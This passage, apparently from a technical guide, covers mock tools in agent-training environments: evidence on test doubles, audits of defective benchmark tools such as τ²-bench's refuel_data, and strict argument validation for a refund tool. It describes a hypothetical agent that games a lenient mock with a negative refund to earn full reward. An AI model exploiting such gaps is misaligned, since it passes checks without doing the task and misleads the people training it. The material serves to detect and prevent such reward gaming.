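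The researchers also interviewed three of the systems' developers and surveyed 105 others. About 82% of respondents always or almost always mocked web services. The interviewees said they replaced components that were slow, hard to set up or dependent on outside resources, and one complained that the team's database tests took 40 minutes. So developers mostly mock services that somebody else runs, whose rules they are least likely to know in full.

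Respondents reported that one of their main difficulties was keeping a mock's behaviour in line with the original. One wrote, "You are always guessing that what you mock will work". A follow-up study, Spadini's *Mock objects for testing Java systems*, found that most mocks date from the first version of a test class and stay for its whole lifetime, so the real component has plenty of time to change.

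None of this measures how many bugs mocks let through, and the evidence on that question is mainly testimony. One developer interviewed by Spadini and colleagues could not remember ever finding a bug with mocks. Trenk and Bly report that Google's engineers adopted mocking frameworks enthusiastically and took several years to notice that the resulting tests needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. Google has a lot of tests, so this deserves some weight, but their chapter gives no counts and no comparison with other kinds of test.

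More reassuringly, about 70% of the 938 distinct components that developers had mocked at least once in the Java study also appeared unmocked in other tests. Those tests had some chance of exposing a wrong assumption built into a mock.

### Errors that nobody tried out

The strongest numbers concern error handling. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 serious production failures, drawn at random from the bug trackers of five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They read the reports, logs and code for each failure and reproduced 73 of them. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

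In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that it could have survived, and then handled it wrongly. Among the other failures the figure was only 25%. Many of the mistakes were basic:

| Mistake in the error-handling code | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| Shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| Contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment | 2% |
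| Was wrong in a way that running the code once would have exposed | 23% |
| Contained a more complex bug | 34% |

In one HBase failure, the program was splitting a table region and deleted the old region's record before creating its replacements. A file-system glitch made the split fail, the error handler only wrote a log message, and data was lost. In MapReduce, an error handler that contained a log message and a "TODO" left jobs hanging across a cluster, and an operator had to log in to each of the 4,000 machines to kill the jobs.

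The study shows that capable teams can leave their error handling untested until production, even in systems built to survive errors. It is not about mocks, and it doesn't show that stand-ins caused these gaps. It also can't show how often error handling goes wrong, because errors that developers handled correctly never became bug reports. An agent trained on a service that always reports success would likewise reach production without having practiced responding to that service's errors.

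These systems had already been tested with random error injection, which makes tools fail at arbitrary moments. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting instead from each piece of error-handling code and writing a test that reaches it. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to write at least one task that produces each error the payment company documents.

### Mocks written by coding agents

Language models now write tests too, and they seem somewhat more likely than people to use mocks. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1.25 million commits (saved changes to code) made during 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author field named a coding agent, and found 48,563 agent commits.

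Agents added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. When they did, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26%. The second gap shrinks when the comparison is within the same repository:

| Repositories | Agents' test commits that add mocks (median) | Others' (median) | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% | Small |
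| 282 with 10–49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | Negligible |

Part of the overall difference probably comes from where agents work. The "others" may also include unlabelled commits written by agents.

Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", which was correct in 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand. Agents had added something named a fake in 32% of the repositories where they used test doubles, while other contributors had done so in 57%. Agents may prefer quick stand-ins to working ones, but the evidence is weak because other contributors made far more commits, which gave them more chances to use each kind at least once, and because programmers use these names loosely.

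Despite their paper's title, Hora and Robbes assessed only whether the tests contained mocks, not whether they were over-mocked. The result still matters when a language model writes training environments, as in Agent World Model. A model that habitually writes `return {"status": "success"}` could produce thousands of permissive services. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but it is easy to guard against by asking the model for a fake and listing the requests it must refuse. Some repositories already give their coding agents similar instructions. The browser-use project tells them never to mock anything except the language model, and Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, three of them related to language models.

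### The case for test doubles

Engineers still use test doubles constantly, for good reasons. Speed is the obvious one, because developers run fast tests more often.

Doubles also isolate the code under test. If every component but one is a mock, a failing test usually points to the component with the bug. With real components, a bug in the order code can also break tests for refunds, shipping and invoices. Fowler considers this isolation an advantage of heavy mocking, though he prefers real components and admits that he has tried the mock-heavy style only on toy programs.

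A test double that always succeeds can still be useful. Trenk and Bly show a credit-card service double that returns `true` for every charge, much like the shop's stub. They use it to test that a payment program rejects an expired card. The program should reject the card before contacting the service, so it doesn't matter what the service would have returned.

For agent training, the most relevant advantage of test doubles is that they can produce rare errors on demand. A programmer could wait months for a real payment company to report a conflicting operation, but a Saboteur reports one on every call. Yuan and colleagues found that a unit test, which exercises a small piece of code on its own, could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures they studied, so teams harmed by untested error handling could often have tested it without a large cluster. Their sample test for an HBase failure simulates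 a server that has become unreachable.

### Where the comparison with training breaks down

A test runs on a program that is already written, so a gap in the test double can hide a bug but not create one. In training, the agent's behaviour changes in response to whatever earns reward with the double, so a gap can also create faults in the agent.

Suppose, for example, that an agent using the fake refund tool should refund $20 of the $45 paid for order A100, and the grader checks that the table shows 2000 cents refunded. The agent refunds the full $45 by mistake, then sends a second request for −2500 cents. The fake checks only that the amount is not too large, so it accepts the request, the total falls to 2000, and the rollout earns a reward of 1. With a real payment company, the customer would already be owed the full $45, and a negative refund would not recover the extra $25.

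A programmer could use this fake for years without noticing the gap, because ordinary refund code never sends a negative amount, but a policy tries many different calls. If one rollout in 1,000 finds this trick, a batch of 800 rollouts has a 55% chance of containing it, and it is almost certain to appear within ten batches. If the other seven rollouts in its group fail, the update strongly reinforces the trick.

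A programmer who sees every test pass may get suspicious, open the stub and realise that it would have let any code pass. A training update uses only the reward, so somebody has to read the rollouts to catch the same problem in a mock API.

The isolation argument is much weaker for agents. The developers Spadini and colleagues interviewed stopped using mocks when they wanted to test the connection between their program and an outside service. A refund agent's job is mostly handling that connection, because it has to make a valid request, read the reply and decide what to do next. The always-successful card service worked for the expired-card test because the program never needed its reply, but few agent tasks can be done without the service's replies.

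A test's author also knows roughly which calls the program will make, so Meszaros can advise building only the functions a test needs. An agent may call any tool on its list, in any order, with any arguments, so a double with a few canned answers will soon return something that makes no sense. A stub might report that order A100 has already been refunded while `get_order` shows that it hasn't. A unit test that makes one call would never expose the contradiction, but an agent could learn from it that error messages are unreliable.

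The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. An empty error handler always does nothing, but a language model may respond sensibly to an error that was absent from its training. The software evidence is a good reason to test how an agent responds to errors, but it doesn't predict how often those responses will be wrong.

### Practices that carry over

Trenk and Bly recommend that the team that owns a service write and maintain its fake, because that team knows best which requests the service rejects and hears first when its rules change. Google Testing Blog's *Testing on the Toilet* (2018) advises other teams not to write their own fake unless they can keep it in sync with the real service. A bank training an agent on its internal tools can follow this advice by asking its payments team for a fake, but a small shop that depends on an outside payment company usually can't. Ownership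 also doesn't guarantee a strict fake, since Stripe's own stripe-mock is permissive.

When developers can run a service's software on their own machines, the Google Testing Blog suggests starting a private copy of the real server, known as a hermetic server, for each test. It is slower than a fake but has all the real checks. An agent that works with an open-source database could train on the database itself, restored to the same state before each rollout.

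Where a developer has to write the fake, it needs tests of its own. The usual method is a contract test, which makes the same calls to the fake and to the real service and expects the same behaviour from both. This one checks for double refunds:

```python
def check_repeat_refund(service, order_id, full_price):
    first = service.issue_refund(order_id=order_id, amount=full_price, currency="usd")
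    second = service.issue_refund(order_id=order_id, amount=full_price, currency="usd")
    assert "error" not in first
    assert "error" in second
```

The shop's original stub fails this check because it reports success twice. The check can also expose the confusion between dollars and cents. A programmer who assumes amounts are in dollars would run it with a full price of 45. On that programmer's own fake, the first refund would use up the $45 and the second would fail, so the check would pass. The payment company's test environment would treat each request as 45 cents and accept both, so the check would fail there.

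Python Speed's *Fast tests for slow services* suggests running the slow half of such a test once a night, using a test account. The ClawsBench team did something similar when it compared its mocks with replies from real accounts. This method covers only the calls that somebody thought to include, and a developer can't trigger an outage at a live payment company to compare it with the fake's version. For those failures, the developer has to rely on documentation and records of past incidents.

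No fake will support every feature of the real service. Trenk and Bly recommend that a fake raise an error as soon as a program uses a feature the fake doesn't support. In training, that error should stop the rollout and alert the developer. If the agent received the error as an ordinary reply, it might learn that the real service lacks the feature.

Meszaros advises keeping at least one test that uses no double, and Fowler insists on broader tests of the whole system, whichever testing style a team prefers. For the refund agent, this could mean running a few dozen tasks in the payment company's test environment before deployment. That is far too few to train on, but enough to discover that the agent requests every refund in the wrong unit.

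## Auditing each tool against what it advertises

A contract test needs a real service to compare with. A developer who inherits a mock with 40 tools may not have access to one, but they do have everything the agent reads about each tool. Bellibatlu and colleagues built an audit that treats a tool's description as a contract. It runs the tool and checks whether the stored data changed as described.

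Earlier audits of agent benchmarks mostly examined tasks and graders. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) found that 92 of 496 grader verdicts differed from those of experts. Repairing those graders would not fix any faults in the tools.

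### The procedure

1. Collect everything the agent can read about the tool: its description, its schema, any instructions in the prompt, and the messages it returns.
2. Turn each statement into a clause that a program can evaluate as true or false, and record which sentence it came from.
3. Reset the environment and save a copy of the stored data.
4. Call the tool. One call should satisfy every clause, and each of the others should break a single precondition.
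5. Save a second copy of the data after each call, then reset again.
6. Compare the two copies and the reply with the clauses.

The description of the shop's refund tool reads, "Refund all or part of an order. Amounts are in cents." Its schema requires an order number, a whole-number amount and a currency. A developer could derive four clauses from this: a successful call adds the amount to the order's refunded total; the amount must be above zero and no more than what is left to refund; a call without a required argument returns an error; and the currency affects the outcome.

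The second clause requires some interpretation, because the description doesn't mention earlier refunds. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave that interpretation to a person or a language model that reads the text. Their software checks only that each quoted sentence appears in the place given in the contract.

A few lines of Python can run the calls:

```python
from copy import deepcopy

START = deepcopy(ORDERS)

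def probe(tool, **arguments):
    ORDERS.clear()
    ORDERS.update(deepcopy(START))          # reset
    try:
        reply = tool(**arguments)
    except Exception as crash:
        reply = {"crash": type(crash).__name__}
    return START, reply, deepcopy(ORDERS)   # before, reply, after
```

Here are the results for the working fake that replaced the shop's original stub. Every call is for order A100, which cost 4500 cents.

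| Amount and currency | Reply | Refunded total, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4500, "usd" | Success | 0 → 4500 | As described |
| 4501, "usd" | Error | 0 → 0 | As described |
| 4500, no currency | Success | 0 → 4500 | Accepts a call without a required argument |
| 4500, "eur" | Success | 0 → 4500 | Ignores the currency |
| −2500, "usd" | Success | 0 → −2500 | Accepts a negative refund |
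| "4500" as text, "usd" | Crash | 0 → 0 | Gives the agent no usable error |

The comparison should cover the whole order table, since a refund of A100 that also changed A101 would be a defect too. Tool descriptions rarely include a requirement that other records stay unchanged. When Bellibatlu and colleagues add a requirement like this, they mark it as their own assumption and don't count violations among their headline findings.

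To test whether an argument matters, the auditor needs two values that should produce different results. One of the researchers' false alarms came from an airline tool that updates the number of bags on a reservation. The checker called it with the number already on the reservation, so nothing changed and the tool appeared to ignore its argument.

### Six classes of defect

Bellibatlu and colleagues define each class by what a program can observe: the data before and after the call, the arguments and the reply.

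| Class | Definition | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is absent | The tool reports a refund and the order table stays the same |
| Unenforced precondition | A call breaks a stated condition, and the tool returns no error or changes the data anyway | The tool refunds an order that the shop has already refunded in full |
| Ignored argument | The final data is the same whatever value the agent gives an argument that should matter | Requests for $20 and $45 both refund $45 |
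| Partial effect | At least one advertised change happens and at least one doesn't | The tool records the refund but never sends the promised email |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls leaves the data breaking a rule that should always hold | After two valid refunds, the shop's daily total no longer matches the sum of its refunds |
| Reset leak | The data after a reset differs from the original data | Order A100 still shows a refund when the next rollout begins |

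The researchers found the first four classes of defect in published benchmarks and have seen the last two only in tools they broke on purpose. They chose the classes after finding defects in two of the four benchmarks they audited, so it's not surprising that those defects fit the classes.

The checker looks for a phantom effect only if, under the contract, a success message means that every promised change has taken place. Otherwise it could flag accurate replies, such as a payment company's "pending" response before the customer has the money.

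### A refill for a suspended phone line

The telecoms part of τ²-bench has a tool called `refuel_data`, which adds mobile data to a customer's line and charges for it. According to its description, the tool raises an error unless the line is active and belongs to the customer.

Bellibatlu and colleagues turned the first condition into a clause requiring the line with the requested number to have the status Active. If it doesn't, the tool must raise an error and leave the data unchanged. Their program searched the stored data for arguments that would violate the clause and found customer C1003, who owns a suspended line, L1009. It then requested 40 GB on that line.

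| | Required by the contract | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | An error | "Successfully added 40.0 GB of data for line L1009 for $80.00" |
| Added data on the line | 0 GB | 40 GB |
| Customer's bill | No change | A new draft bill for $80 |

The code that should enforce the check is still in the file, but it is commented out, so Python skips it. Once the researchers restored the code, refilling a suspended line raised an error.

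An agent trained on the broken version could learn to sell data without looking up the line's status. It would never need to reactivate a line first.

### Exposure, reach and changed verdicts

A defect in a tool doesn't necessarily affect any scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to run together.

A task is exposed if its grader reads data that the defect could have made wrong. For `refuel_data`, this applies to 1,135 of the 2,285 telecoms tasks. (That is the full generated set. The τ²-bench paper evaluates only about 114 of them.)

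A rollout triggers the defect when it tries to refill a line that isn't active. None of the reference solutions does this, because all 1,120 that use the tool make the same call, on an active line.

A defect changes a verdict if the grader would have decided differently with a repaired tool. Since no reference solution reached the defect, the researchers modified all 1,120 of them to suspend the line just before the refill and reactivate it just afterwards. The grader gave every modified sequence full reward with the broken tool and failed every one with the repaired tool.

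Those failures are reasonable, because the repaired tool refuses the refill and the customer ends up without the data. A real agent could read the error, reactivate the line and try again, which a fixed list of calls can't do. The problem is the full reward for billing a suspended line. The number 1,120 depends on how the researchers built the test, so it doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

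A second τ²-bench defect had a different result. The tool `cancel_reservation` never makes the cancelled seats available again, which could affect all 50 airline tasks because their grader compares the entire database with an expected one. But the grader produces the expected database by running the reference solution through the same tool, so the seats are missing from both copies and the comparison can't detect the error. Repairing the tool changed no verdicts on the reference solutions that the researchers replayed or on six sequences that they built to trigger the defect.

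For training, the number to find out is how often agents reach either defect. Reference solutions are a poor guide to this because they show what a competent agent does, while a policy in training tries many worse actions. The researchers couldn't measure it because they had no agent rollouts for their replay. A developer with training logs could do so by counting the refills of lines that weren't active.

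### Patient records that never change

MedAgentBench includes a tool that is described as updating patient records but doesn't change them, which is a clear example of a phantom effect. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) chose this design and say so in *MedAgentBench*. Only requests that read data reach the simulated record server. When an agent submits a change, the benchmark checks that the request is valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and then reports success.

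Bellibatlu and colleagues had no automatic checker for this benchmark, so they applied the same reasoning by hand. They object to the false success message sent to the agent, not to the missing write itself.

Of the 150 tasks that call for a change, 60 have graders that check only the transcript. The graders for the other 90 also read the stored records, but they still use the transcript to check the change itself. The 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested scored between 0% and 71.33% on these 150 tasks. Those scores measure how often a model wrote the right request, but a reader could mistake them for the share of records that a model updated correctly.

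This design would be worse for training than one that merely fails to reward checking. Suppose an agent records a blood-pressure reading, then looks it up to confirm and finds nothing. The agent might submit the reading again, which on a real server could create a duplicate, or report a fault that the grader doesn't expect. Every check would contradict the success message, so the agent could easily learn that checking causes trouble.

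### What the audit found and what it missed

The main audit covered 34 tools in four benchmarks: three in MedAgentBench, 19 in τ²-bench, seven in AgentDojo and five in MM-ToolSandbox. AgentDojo tests agents' resistance to malicious instructions, and MM-ToolSandbox tests tool use with images as well as text. The audit confirmed seven defects in tools. It also confirmed that MedAgentBench grades changes from the transcript, which is a property of the grader rather than of a tool.

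| Benchmark and tool | Advertised behaviour | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, record updates | The request was executed | Nothing changes |
| τ²-bench, `refuel_data` | The line must be active | Any line will do |
| τ²-bench, `cancel_reservation` | None that covers seats; only a log message admits the gap | The seats stay taken |
| AgentDojo, `update_scheduled_transaction` | The agent can change whether a payment recurs | The agent can turn recurrence on but not off |
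| AgentDojo, `reserve_car_rental` | The reservation has an end time | The end time appears in the success message but not in the stored data |
| AgentDojo, `invite_user_to_slack` | The invitation goes to the user's email address | The code never uses the address |
| MM-ToolSandbox, `venmo_social` | The agent can choose how to sort the results | The code drops the choice |

The recurring-payment defect is a common Python mistake. The code tests `if recurring:`, which evaluates to false both when the agent omits the argument and when the agent sets it to false. The tool then skips the change but reports that it updated the payment. A refund tool that used `if amount:` to check whether an amount was present would have the same problem, because it would treat 0 as missing.

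These totals can't show how common such defects are, because the researchers chose two of the benchmarks for defects they already knew about. Only AgentDojo has a usable rate, because after the main audit the researchers checked all 25 of its tools that change data. At least five behave differently from their descriptions. That rate applies to only one benchmark, and the researchers already knew about or suspected four of the five defects.

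The fifth defect was new. According to its description, `cancel_calendar_event` removes an event from the calendar. It marks the event as cancelled, but both tools that list events still return it. Because the stored status does change, an auditor who only checks that something happened would miss the defect.

The researchers also tested their checker by inserting defects into working tools:

| Inserted defect | Number inserted | Number caught |
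|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | 7 | 5 |
| Unenforced precondition | 7 | 1 |
| Ignored argument | 21 | 4 |
| Partial effect | 8 | 1 |
| Invariant break | 8 | 0 |

The checker missed 33 of these 51 defects, and another seven ended in an error or couldn't be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause that covered the defect, but none of the test calls made the broken tool behave differently from the original. Some of the inserted changes may have had no effect. More clauses would therefore have helped very little, and the checker needed better calls. It had the same weakness on τ²-bench, where it couldn't test 96 of 180 clauses because no call reached the necessary data.

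A developer who already has logs of agents using the mock can replay those calls as tests. This should help, since an agent's calls at least contain real order numbers and plausible amounts. The researchers planned to use recorded calls but never built that part.

False alarms are less of a problem. All 25 of the checker's flags on deliberately broken tools were correct, though it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects.

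For a first pass, reading the code is probably the better use of time. The researchers found seven of the eight problems in the main audit that way, and the eighth with a simple scan for suspicious patterns. The scan looks for:

- a fixed success message in a function that changes data
- a check that someone has turned into a comment
- an argument that appears only in a log entry or a reply
- a test such as `if recurring:` where false, zero or an empty value would be meaningful
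- a pair of tools, such as book and cancel, where the second never touches something the first one writes

Across all the tools, the scan flagged 14 of the 17 places in the code with confirmed defects and raised nine false alarms. These results overstate the scan's accuracy, because the researchers designed several checks around defects they had already seen. The scan would also miss the shop's original `issue_refund`, because that function doesn't change any data.

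### Testing tools that a model wrote

Reading the code is harder when a language model has written hundreds of environments. Two teams have instead built similar checks into the process that generates the tools.

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan et al., 2026) uses a coding agent to write tools for tasks that span several services, such as reserving a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. It runs each tool to check that look-ups return the right information without changing anything, and that tools that create, update or delete records make the intended change, which it confirms with a later query. It also tries invalid inputs and conflicting operations. If a tool fails, the coding agent repairs it and the tool is tested again.

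The later query usefully supplements the comparison of stored data because it tests what the agent can see. It would reveal that AgentDojo's cancelled events still appear in the calendar.

In *StateForge*, Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026) save the data before and after each call in a test sequence, much as Bellibatlu and colleagues do. Tools that read must leave the data unchanged, and tools that write may change only what their specifications allow. Calls with invalid arguments or unmet business rules must fail explicitly. The team discarded any environment it couldn't repair and kept 544.

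Fei and colleagues allow a refused call to change the data. A real service might record the failed attempt or lock an account after several failures. The specification should therefore list what a failure changes, or the auditor will report correct behaviour as a defect.

Neither team reports how many tools failed these tests, or whether agents trained on the tested tools did any better. A tool can also pass such tests by matching its specification perfectly and still differ from any real service, because the same process produces both the specification and the code. Fei and colleagues work out each task's correct outcome by running a sequence of calls through the tools, so a defect that the tests missed could become part of the correct answer, as the missing airline seats did in τ²-bench.

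### Comparing replies with the real service

A mock can pass an audit of its description just because the description is vague. If the refund tool's entire description were "Handles refunds", hardly any behaviour would contradict it. Li and colleagues instead compared the mock office services in *ClawsBench* with the real ones. They captured 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts and wrote 328 tests to check that the mocks' replies had the same structure. They made or refreshed all the recordings within two weeks of their experiments, so the real services had little time to change.

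Here are the 11 recurring bugs they found in their own mocks, starting with the most frequent. The refund examples are illustrations.

| Bug | Refund example |
|---|---|
| The reply to a change contains too much | The mock returns the whole order, but the real service returns only the refund's number and status |
| An empty field is present instead of absent | The mock returns an empty `reason`, but the real service leaves `reason` out |
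| The reply ignores the requested format | A request for a summary returns the full record |
| An empty list has the wrong form | For a customer with no refunds, one service returns `{}` and the other returns `{"items": []}` |
| Default values appear when they shouldn't | The mock includes every setting, but the real service omits those left at their defaults |
| Lists contain too much detail | A list of refunds includes everything that a look-up of one refund would return |
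| Different kinds of record have the same fields | The mock describes card refunds and store credit identically |
| Built-in records are missing | A real account starts with a standard list of refund reasons, but the mock's list is empty |
| Nested information is in the wrong place | The mock puts the city beside the address, not inside it |
| A change has the wrong side effects | The mock closes an order after a partial refund, but the real service leaves it open |
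| A calculated value never changes | The amount left to refund stays at 4500 after a refund |

Eight of the 11 concern the structure of a reply. An agent can come to depend on these, even though they look minor. For example, if the mock returns the whole order after every refund, the agent never needs to look up what is left to refund. On the real service it would have to make that extra call, which it would not have learned to do in training.

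None of the 11 is a missing refusal. The mocks may still accept requests they should refuse, because a comparison with recorded replies covers only the requests that somebody recorded. To find missing refusals this way, a developer has to send bad requests to the real service, preferably in its test environment, and record the errors. Recordings can also catch differences that no description mentions, and an audit of the description can suggest which bad requests to record.

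### Whether disclosure makes a gap harmless

Every mock simplifies something, so an auditor needs a way to tell a defect from a reasonable shortcut. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a strict rule that a simplification is harmless exactly when the agent has been told about it. The developer's intentions, code comments and papers don't count, because the agent sees none of them. By this rule, MedAgentBench would have no tool defect if its reply had included a notice that the server doesn't store changes.

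The rule makes sense for a benchmark. If a tool checks a line's status according to its description, an agent that reads this and then sells data to a suspended line has made a fairly understandable mistake. The same behaviour would be the agent's fault if the description had warned that the tool doesn't check. Disclosure also gives the auditor something definite to look for, so they don't have to guess what a developer meant.

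It works less well for training. If the shop adds "This test version accepts amounts in any format" to the refund tool's description, the tool matches its description and passes the audit. But every format still earns the same reward, so training still doesn't teach the agent to stop entering amounts written as text.

Disclosure could even make things worse by pointing out a shortcut. If the description of `refuel_data` stated that the tool also works on suspended lines, an agent could save a call by not reactivating the line. An agent penalized for each call would then score higher by skipping that step.

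However, a model might learn to take the shortcut only when it sees the sentence disclosing the gap, and go back to checking when the sentence is gone. An agent trained on an undisclosed gap has no such cue. None of these teams trained agents on disclosed and undisclosed versions of the same gap, so we don't know which effect is stronger. It seems unwise to rely on the sentence until someone makes that comparison.

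A more useful test for training is whether closing the gap would change any reply or reward in the agent's rollouts. The airline's missing seats would pass this test if the agent never tried to book them again in any rollout, even though it doesn't know about the gap. The lenient refund amounts would fail with or without the disclosure.

### Repairing the code or the description

Bellibatlu and colleagues count either a corrected description or corrected code as a full fix, since either one removes the contradiction. For training, the choice should depend on the real service. If it enforces a rule, the mock's code should too. Deleting the active-line condition from the description of `refuel_data` would be quick and would satisfy the audit, but the mock would still bill suspended lines, and the agent would learn from that behavior.

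If the real service doesn't match the tool's description either, the description should change rather than the code. For example, if the real calendar keeps cancelled events in its listings, the code of `cancel_calendar_event` is correct and its description is wrong.

Sometimes the correct behaviour takes too much work to build. If MedAgentBench stored changes, for instance, it would also have to undo them before the next task. A developer can more easily change the tool's reply so that it accurately reports what the tool did, but MedAgentBench's graders search the transcript for the words "POST request accepted". If a developer reworded the message without updating the graders, the graders would miss every change that agents submitted. After any repair, a developer should rerun the reference solutions as well as the audit.

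Bellibatlu and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of MedAgentBench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo on September 12, 2026. MM-ToolSandbox doesn't accept outside reports. Anyone who trains on a copy of these benchmarks should check whether that copy still has the defects.

The audit of the refund tool found four problems. Three need fixes in the code, which should refuse a call without a currency, refuse a negative amount, and return a readable error when it receives text instead of a number. The fourth is that the tool ignores the currency it is given, and the fix depends on the payment company. Razorpay's refund call has no currency argument, so a shop that uses Razorpay should delete `currency` from the schema, which also removes the need to check for a missing currency. Stripe accepts one, so a shop that uses Stripe should keep the argument and make the code check it.

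## Rejecting malformed and invalid arguments

The audit left three faults to fix in the refund tool's code. From here on, the shop uses Stripe, so the tool also has to check the currency it receives. Even if a developer patched these faults one by one, the next tool would probably have the same ones, because the usual libraries accept bad arguments by default.

### Lenient by default

Tool schemas are written in JSON Schema. According to JSON Schema's *object*, listed arguments are optional and unlisted ones are allowed by default. The refund tool's schema handles missing arguments with a `required` list, but it has no rule about extra ones, so a validator that applies it correctly will still accept `priority`.

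Validators ignore some rules in a schema. For example, a validator may accept "next Tuesday" in a field marked `"format": "date"`. JSON Schema's *release notes* (2019) explain that format checking is now off by default because validators supported formats so unevenly, and jsonschema's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for a widely used Python validator, confirm that developers have to switch it on. Validators also ignore misspelled rules without warning. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, tells validators to treat an unknown rule as a note that doesn't affect the result, so a developer who types `"minimun": 1` sets no minimum.

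Many Python developers check arguments with Pydantic, a library that validates incoming data against a class. By default, Pydantic ignores extra fields and tries to convert values to the right type, according to its *Configuration* documentation. It converts the text "123" to the number 123 and, according to *Conversion Table*, "yes" and "on" to true. *Strict mode* notes that conversion is useful for web addresses and environment variables, where everything arrives as text.

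Ignoring extra fields can cost money, though. Suppose the shop makes `amount` optional, with a full refund as the default, and an agent trying to refund $20 misspells the field as `amout`. Pydantic drops the unknown field, so the tool uses the default and refunds all $45.

Python does little argument checking. It rejects an unexpected argument unless the function has a catch-all such as `**unknown`, which the original `issue_refund` had. It doesn't enforce type hints, so a function declared with `amount: int` accepts text.

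| Software | What it lets through | How to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| JSON Schema | Missing arguments | List them under `required` |
| JSON Schema | Unlisted arguments | `"additionalProperties": false` |
| JSON Schema | Text in the wrong format | Switch on format checking in the validator |
| Pydantic | Extra fields | `extra="forbid"` |
| Pydantic | Text in place of a number | `strict=True` |
| Python | Any argument name, if the function has a catch-all | Remove the catch-all, or validate what it collects |
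| Python | Any type | Check the type in code |

### Three layers of checks

The refund tool needs checks on the shape of a call, on its values, and on the stored data. The shape check covers names, types and required arguments:

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict

class RefundRequest(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", strict=True)
    order_id: str
    amount: int
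    currency: str
```

This class refuses the text "4500", the extra `priority` and a call with no currency. It still accepts −2500 cents in a currency named "banana". The value check covers ranges, permitted values and formats, and it takes three changed lines inside the class:

```python
    order_id: str = Field(pattern=r"^A[0-9]{3}$")
    amount: int = Field(ge=1)
    currency: Literal["usd", "eur"]
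```

(`Field` comes from Pydantic and `Literal` from Python's `typing` module.)

Some values are fine separately and wrong together. The refund tool has no such pair, but a tool that searches past refunds by date would need one more check:

```python
class RefundSearch(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", strict=True)
    start: date
    end: date

    @model_validator(mode="after")
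    def dates_in_order(self):
        if self.end < self.start:
            raise ValueError("end must not be before start")
        return self
```

Pydantic's strict mode can reject valid dates. JSON has no date type, so an agent has to send dates as text, which strict mode accepts when Pydantic parses the JSON itself. If the developer's code converts the JSON into a Python dictionary first, Pydantic receives the dates as ordinary strings and rejects them all.

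Preconditions come last, because they need the order table. To test one of them, the table gets an order that nobody has paid for:

```python
ORDERS["A102"] = {"customer": "C9", "paid": 0, "refunded": 0, "currency": "usd"}

def refuse(field, message):
    return {"error": {"field": field, "message": message}}

def issue_refund(**arguments):
    try:                                             # shape and value
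        request = RefundRequest.model_validate(arguments)
    except ValidationError as problem:
        first = problem.errors()[0]
        return refuse(first["loc"][0], first["msg"])

    order = ORDERS.get(request.order_id)             # preconditions
    if order is None:
        return refuse("order_id", "No such order.")
    if order["paid"] == 0:
        return refuse("order_id", "The customer has not paid for this order.")
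    if request.currency != order["currency"]:
        return refuse("currency", "The currency does not match the payment.")
    if request.amount > order["paid"] - order["refunded"]:
        return refuse("amount", "The amount is greater than what is left to refund.")

    order["refunded"] += request.amount
    return {"status": "success"}
```

The function again has a catch-all parameter, but it now passes everything the parameter collects to the validator. It also finishes every check before changing the table, so a rejected call leaves the data unchanged.

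| Call | Layer | Message |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 4500, no currency | Shape | Field required |
| A100, "4500" as text, "usd" | Shape | Input should be a valid integer |
| A100, 4500, "usd", plus `priority` | Shape | Extra inputs are not permitted |
| A100, −2500, "usd" | Value | Input should be greater than or equal to 1 |
| A100, 4500, "USD" | Value | Input should be 'usd' or 'eur' |
| A999, 4500, "usd" | Precondition | No such order. |
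| A102, 4500, "usd" | Precondition | The customer has not paid for this order. |
| A100, 4500, "eur" | Precondition | The currency does not match the payment. |
| A101, 1200, "usd" | Precondition | The amount is greater than what is left to refund. |

All six of the audit's calls now behave as described. The developer should also publish the new rules to the agent. Pydantic can generate the tool's schema from the class, which keeps the two consistent. Preconditions can go only in the plain-language description, and they are easy to lose, like the one in τ²-bench's `refuel_data` whose check was disabled.

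### SynthTools

A language model that simulates a tool needs the same separation. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 73,883 tools with no code behind them and had a model simulate each one in two stages. In the first stage, parameter validation, ordinary code checks the tool's name, its required arguments and their types, and then the model checks meaning, such as whether two arguments contradict each other or the stored data. The simulator returns an error for the first problem it finds. If the call passes, the model writes the response in the second stage.

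The team sent each tool eight to ten difficult calls, and a second model judged the replies. The simulator correctly handled 95.9% of calls with structural errors, but only 83.6% of calls with semantic errors and 82.5% of valid calls. In one case, it calculated metrics for a period that ended before it started. In another, it returned an error message about an unknown record with the success status code 200, so a program that read only the code would have missed the error.

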